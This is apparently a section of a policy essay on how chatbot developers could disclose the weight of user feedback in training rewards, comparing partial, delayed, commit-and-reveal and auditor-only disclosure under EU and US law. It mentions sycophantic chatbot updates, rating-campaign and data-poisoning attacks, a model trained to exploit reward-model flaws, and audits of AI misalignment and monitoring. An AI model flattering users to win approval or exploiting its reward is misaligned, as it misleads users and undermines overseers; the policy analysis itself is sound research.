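Partial disclosure would cover levels 1 to 3. The developer would disclose its signals and their weights but withhold its filtering rules, ratings and reward model. This fits the evidence that attackers gained most from seeing the data and would gain a good deal from learning filters that are easy to satisfy.

In 2019, the EU adopted a regulation that set similar limits on disclosure for search rankings. Marketplaces and search engines had to explain the main factors behind their rankings and how important each one was. They did not have to reveal their algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let people harm consumers by manipulating the results.

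Levels 2 and 3 would still help the organizers of a rating campaign choose which signals to use, but would give little extra help to a poisoner like the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, who needed only level 1.

A developer that considers its exact weights too valuable to publish could give ranges. In the first section's example of a business plan with a fatal flaw, the flattering response gets a higher reward than the frank one if user feedback has more than half the weight of helpfulness. If the developer says that helpfulness counts for 50–60% of the reward and user feedback for 5–15%, the ratio of user feedback to helpfulness is at most 15/50, or 0.3, so readers know that the frank response gets the higher reward. If the range for user feedback is 20–35%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.7, and readers cannot tell which response gets the higher reward.

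Rivals can also learn a lot from published ranges. A rival testing four values for each of five weights has 1,024 combinations to try. If the ranges rule out two of the four values for every weight, only 32 combinations remain, which cuts the search by 97%. The developer's main protection is that the scales of its scores stay private, and it has the same protection if it publishes exact weights.

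Without those scales, the public cannot interpret the weights well either, so a measure of influence might serve both the public and the developer better. The developer could score 10,000 pairs of responses with its full reward, score them again without user feedback, and publish how often the winner changes. If it changes in 300 pairs, user feedback decides 3% of comparisons. If it changes in 3,000, user feedback decides 30%, and people have good reason to test the chatbot for flattery. This figure already takes the scales into account, and a rival could not copy it into its own reward. An outsider should choose the pairs, though, because a company could pick prompts on which flattery hardly matters.

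### Redactions under California's SB 53

A company that discloses only part of its method can leave something out without anyone noticing. California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, addresses this by requiring companies to label what they remove.

California requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

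If this rule applied to rewards, a company might write that it had withheld the weight on thumbs ratings to protect a trade secret. That would confirm that thumbs ratings have a weight, which is a level 2 disclosure. Meta voluntarily did something similar when it marked a chart in its heart experiment "Numbers redacted". By contrast, readers of OpenAI's short summary of its training data can't tell what the company left out.

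However, SB 53 does not cover reward composition. The required framework must cover ten topics, such as how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and protects its models from theft. The report on a new model includes its intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. A chatbot's praise for bad business plans would not meet that definition, so its developer would not have to disclose this behavior and would have no information about it to redact.

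The law's supporters and critics disagree about how well the state can check what companies publish. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more hopeful. They describe a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. They note that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but think California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

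The five-year rule at least gives investigators an original to compare with the redacted version. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

### User data in the EU's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content* explains that the summary covers every stage of training, including post-training. The summary leaves out data that a model uses only while answering, unless the model learns from it.

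Developers have to report whether they used data from people's interactions with the model or with their other services, such as email or social media, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*. A thumbs-up on a response would probably count. But a developer could answer without distinguishing ratings from conversations, so this is a level 1 disclosure.

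The template asks for much more about some other sources. For text collected from the web, most developers have to list the top 10% of the domain names they used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the level of detail varies by source to protect trade secrets. The Commission has therefore judged which secrets matter, which California did not do explicitly in AB 2013, the training data law that xAI is challenging.

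Developers who fail to provide the summary risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could enforce this from 2 August 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. Mishcon de Reya also points out that the template's question about user data helps people exercise their privacy rights. For that purpose, knowing whether a company used their data matters more than knowing how much weight it gave a rating.

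### Vague summaries and closed questions

Critics of partial disclosure can cite the summaries that companies posted under AB 2013, which contained almost no new public information about user feedback. Companies usually disclose little when they can decide how much detail to give.

Closed questions would be harder to answer vaguely. A regulator could ask every chatbot developer the following at each release:

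- Do users' ratings have their own term in the reward?
- Has the developer added or removed a user signal since the last release?
- Does user feedback decide more than 10% of comparisons on a standard set of prompts?
- Did return visits or time spent in the app affect which version the developer released?

These questions can be answered in one word, and none of the answers would reveal a filter. If OpenAI had answered the second question on 24 April 2025, outsiders would have known on the first day that GPT‑4o had a new signal based on thumbs ratings. A false "no" is also easier to prove and punish than a vague paragraph. The answers would somewhat encourage organisers of a rating campaign, but ChatGPT's users already know that their ratings count.

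Yes-or-no answers can still mislead. A developer whose user feedback decides 9.9% of comparisons could truthfully answer "no" to the third question, and companies might adjust their rewards to stay just under the limit. That might be good if the regulator has set a sensible limit.

### Publishing after a delay

OpenAI, Cursor and Meta all described faults they had already fixed, and no known attack followed. However, those companies chose what to disclose and when. A rule requiring publication after a fixed delay would also cover settings that had caused no trouble and settings the company would rather not disclose.

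Delay protects a rule only if the developer changes the rule before publication. Suppose a developer has a constant chance c of changing a particular filter each month. The chance that the filter is still in use after m months is:

chance still in use = (1 − c)^m

If a company has a 10% chance of changing a filter each month, the filter has a 90% chance of still being in use after one month, 53% after six and 28% after a year. A campaign that learned the filter after 30 days would usually find it still in use. If the monthly chance of a change is 50%, the filter has a 50% chance of still being in use after one month and less than 2% after six. The right delay therefore depends on how often a company changes its filters, which outsiders don't know.

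A company can update its model often without changing the reward. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, a model goes through 144 versions in 30 days, and details of the first would be little help in predicting the current one's behaviour. But Cursor could train all 144 versions with the same reward weights and filters. An attacker who learned them on day 30 would then know how the company was scoring version 145.

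For this reason, the publication delay could begin when a developer replaces its settings, with a maximum wait so that the developer cannot avoid publication indefinitely by never replacing them. For example, settings could be published 30 days after they are replaced or one year after they are first used, whichever comes first.

A delay that hinders attackers can also make the information useless to the people who need it most. A 30-day delay would have hidden the new signal in OpenAI's sycophantic update until 24 May 2025, nearly four weeks after the company began to withdraw the update. OpenAI was under no such rule and disclosed the signal on 2 May, 22 days before the rule would have required it.

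Different delays for different levels would reduce this problem. A developer could announce a new signal on the day of release, publish its weight a month later, and reveal a filter only after retiring it. A rollback could also trigger publication within a few days. SB 53 already sets similarly short reporting deadlines, 15 days for a critical safety incident and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But those reports go to the authorities, not the public, and an update that made a chatbot flatter users would probably not count as a critical incident.

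Delaying disclosure would make it less useful to rivals, but not useless. A weight that worked well in January is likely to be a reasonable starting point in April, though the original developer will have had three more months of experiments by then. Old ratings are less suitable for delayed release, because poisoners could study them to estimate what the developer's next round of data will look like.

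### Commit-and-reveal

A company that publishes its settings months later could quietly alter the record first. Suppose it gave user feedback a weight of 0.3 and the chatbot became embarrassingly flattering. When publication is due, the company would have a strong incentive to claim that the weight was 0.1.

Commit-and-reveal prevents this with a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool that turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, but changing a single digit produces a completely different one. For well-designed hash functions such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same fingerprint.

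When training starts, the developer writes its reward settings in a file, adds a long random number, and publishes only the fingerprint:

fingerprint = hash(settings + random number)

Later the company publishes the settings and the random number. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the original. If the company has changed 0.3 to 0.1, the two will not match.

Without the random number, people could guess the settings. Three weights in whole percentages that add up to 100 allow only 5,151 combinations. An ordinary laptop could compute the fingerprint of every combination in under a second and see which one matched. Five weights allow about 4.6 million combinations, which are still easy to search. A 256-bit random number makes the search infeasible, so rivals and campaigners learn nothing from the fingerprint except when the company made it.

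Online casinos use the same method to show gamblers that the house set a result before they bet. No chatbot developer is known to have used it for reward settings, but the mathematics is old and the method costs almost nothing to use.

A matching fingerprint proves that the file has not changed since the company committed to it, but not that the company trained the chatbot with those settings. A dishonest company could commit to a false file, or commit to ten different files and later reveal the one that looked best. A public log that allows one commitment per training run would prevent the company from choosing among files. Preventing it from committing to a false file requires someone to compare the file with the company's internal training records, which means trusting an auditor.

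The same method works for filters. A company could commit to its filtering rules now and reveal them after retiring them. Campaigners could not exploit the rules while they were in use, but the public could eventually check whether the company had, for example, discarded ratings from its critics.

### What auditors have found

Auditor-only disclosure already happens with other safety information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has repeatedly received confidential material from developers and published its conclusions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The review lists public and non-public evidence separately, so readers can see which conclusions they could check themselves.

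Anthropic argued in its Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded, after METR had seen additional non-public material, that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how the two differed, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

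Anthropic published another risk report in August. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), it is 186 pages long and covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR's review of the misalignment section, published on 20 October 2026, is the clearest example of what an auditor can add. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

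Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. They now know that METR has doubts, but they cannot see the examples, so they cannot judge whether METR interpreted them correctly.

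None of these reviews covered the weight given to user feedback. A similar review could, because the material is simpler than a risk assessment. An auditor would need the reward settings, the training records and a set of test prompts, and could report, for example, that user feedback decided 4% of comparisons without revealing any filter. The public part of a risk report can also contain training details. The contents list of *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the August report, includes an item on exposing a model's written reasoning to "grading pressure" in training.

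### Documents for the EU's AI Office

Besides the public summary, the AI Act requires a confidential disclosure that comes closer to covering reward composition than any other rule discussed here. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the main design choices in training and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For a chatbot trained on a combined reward, a full description would name the signals and probably give some idea of their weights.

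The annex also requires the developer to describe how it selected its data, including any cleaning or filtering, so the documentation could reach level 4. The AI Office has to protect trade secrets in what it receives. It can request more information and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

Rivals and attackers would gain almost nothing from this arrangement unless someone leaked the documents. The public would also gain little directly, because the Office does not have to publish what it learns or even say which questions it asked. The documentation would be most useful after a visible failure. For example, if another chatbot suddenly began flattering users, the Office could request the reward settings from before and after the update and compare them.

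### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, offers a way to involve more than one auditor. Under Article 40, approved researchers can obtain non-public data from the largest services to study risks to society. They must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A company can object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose another way to provide what the researchers need.

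For chatbots, this could let outsiders repeat Anthropic's comparison of thumbs ratings with signs of harm. Several teams could study the same ratings and criticise one another's methods, which a single confidential review does not allow. But giving more people access to the ratings also makes a leak more likely, and ratings are the data poisoners would most want.

The Act may not cover this data. Article 40 applies only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. But even if the Commission designated the search feature, researchers might not be entitled to data about how OpenAI trains the chatbot.

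Companies may also resist disclosure. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including its failure to give researchers proper access to public data. Companies would probably resist sharing private ratings even more.

### Auditors' independence

An auditor's conclusion offers little assurance if the company can influence it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

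Anthropic has proposed a looser rule in a draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report any imminent danger. The payment condition would prevent open bribery, but an evaluator who wanted another contract the next year would still have a reason to judge the company leniently.

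An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Judging the reward used to train a chatbot is harder than measuring smoke, but an auditor paid by a chatbot company would face the same temptation to report favorably.

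Government auditors also have conflicts of interest. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI evaluation centre, a supposedly independent part of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that wanted chatbots to be kinder to its policies might want to know which ratings a developer counts, so giving one agency sole access to that information would be risky.

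People also move between auditors, regulators and companies, so an auditor who has seen one company's filters may later work for its competitor. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives confidential reports under SB 53. Such moves are normal in a small field and do not imply misconduct.

### Leaks

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret, but most of those people already work for the company. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking a filtering rule in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one leak among n people is:

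chance of a leak = 1 − 0.995^n

If 200 employees know the rule, the chance of a leak is about 63%. Telling 10 auditors as well raises it to about 65%. If only 10 employees know the rule, telling 10 auditors raises the chance from about 5% to about 10%, so an audit adds more risk when the company guards the secret closely.

Auditors can reduce the risk by reading documents on the company's premises and keeping no copies. SB 53 requires the state office that receives confidential risk summaries to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and it exempts the summaries from public records requests. A regulator that held the filters of every large chatbot in one database would still be an attractive target for hackers.

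### Conclusions the public cannot check

The value of a clean report depends on how often the auditor would have noticed a problem. If p is the chance of a problem before the audit and d is the chance that the auditor detects a real one, the chance that a problem remains after a clean report is:

p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose one chatbot in ten gives users' approval a harmful amount of influence, and auditors never raise a false alarm. If auditors detect 80% of the harmful cases, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem from 10% to about 2%. If they detect only 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%, and readers learn little from the report. In October, METR said it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

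Auditors can measure their detection rate by practising on models with known faults. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, a hidden aim closely related to sycophancy, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could use the model only as a customer would, failed. An auditor who receives only the finished chatbot may therefore miss problems that the reward creates, so auditors should state in their reports what access they had.

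An auditor can also tell readers whether the gaps in a published report matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The public still has to trust METR, but a company can't use redactions to hide an inconvenient fact without the auditor's knowledge. SB 53 would be stronger if it required an independent reviewer to make the same statement about redactions made under it.

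### Proposals in Congress

Several American proposals would give auditors more power over AI companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to make audits mandatory and independent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

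The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three main bills. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December (date confirmed by Targeted News Service). According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block dangerous ones. Companies would also have to report incidents and could face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

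An evaluator who works inside a company could ask to see its reward settings, but neither account mentions a duty to disclose them. The draft lets the government limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", but in context that phrase concerns how fast capabilities grow, so it probably refers to things like computing power rather than thumbs ratings. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

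The two other bills rely on independent organisations to do the testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) was about federal oversight of frontier AI, and nothing in Hashim and colleagues' description of the revised version suggests it would cover how a chatbot learns from user approval.

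An older bill might require broader disclosure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal to require developers to hand over code, training data and "other technical materials" requested by a federal evaluation programme. Reward settings could easily fall under that phrase, and a company that refused would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the programme was meant to test for more dramatic dangers, and it would still have to decide that flattery was worth investigating.

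Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. They could then add a sentence requiring developers to show evaluators which user signals affect training and how much.

### The three forms compared

The table is based on three assumptions: partial disclosure covers levels 1 to 3, delayed disclosure eventually includes retired filters but not ratings, and auditors see everything.

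| Test | Partial | Delayed | Auditor-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to rivals | Some, because weights or ranges give them a starting point, though the scales of the scores stay private | Some, because old settings can still be a good starting point, but the developer keeps a head start | Very little, unless an auditor leaks the details or joins a rival |
| Help to rating campaigns | Some, because organisers learn which signals to target, but not how to pass the filters | Little if the developer has changed its rules, and a good deal if it still uses them | Almost none, because organisers see only the conclusion |
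| Help to poisoners | Little, because known attacks through ratings need only level 1, and the data stays private | Little from old weights, but more from old filters that resemble the current ones | Almost none without a leak, though a leak of filters or ratings would be serious |
| What the public can check | Which signals count and roughly how much, in time to test a new release, but not whether the company's account is true | More detail, which a commitment protects from rewriting, but too late for a fault that lasts only days | Only the auditor's conclusion, which depends on the auditor's access, skill and independence |
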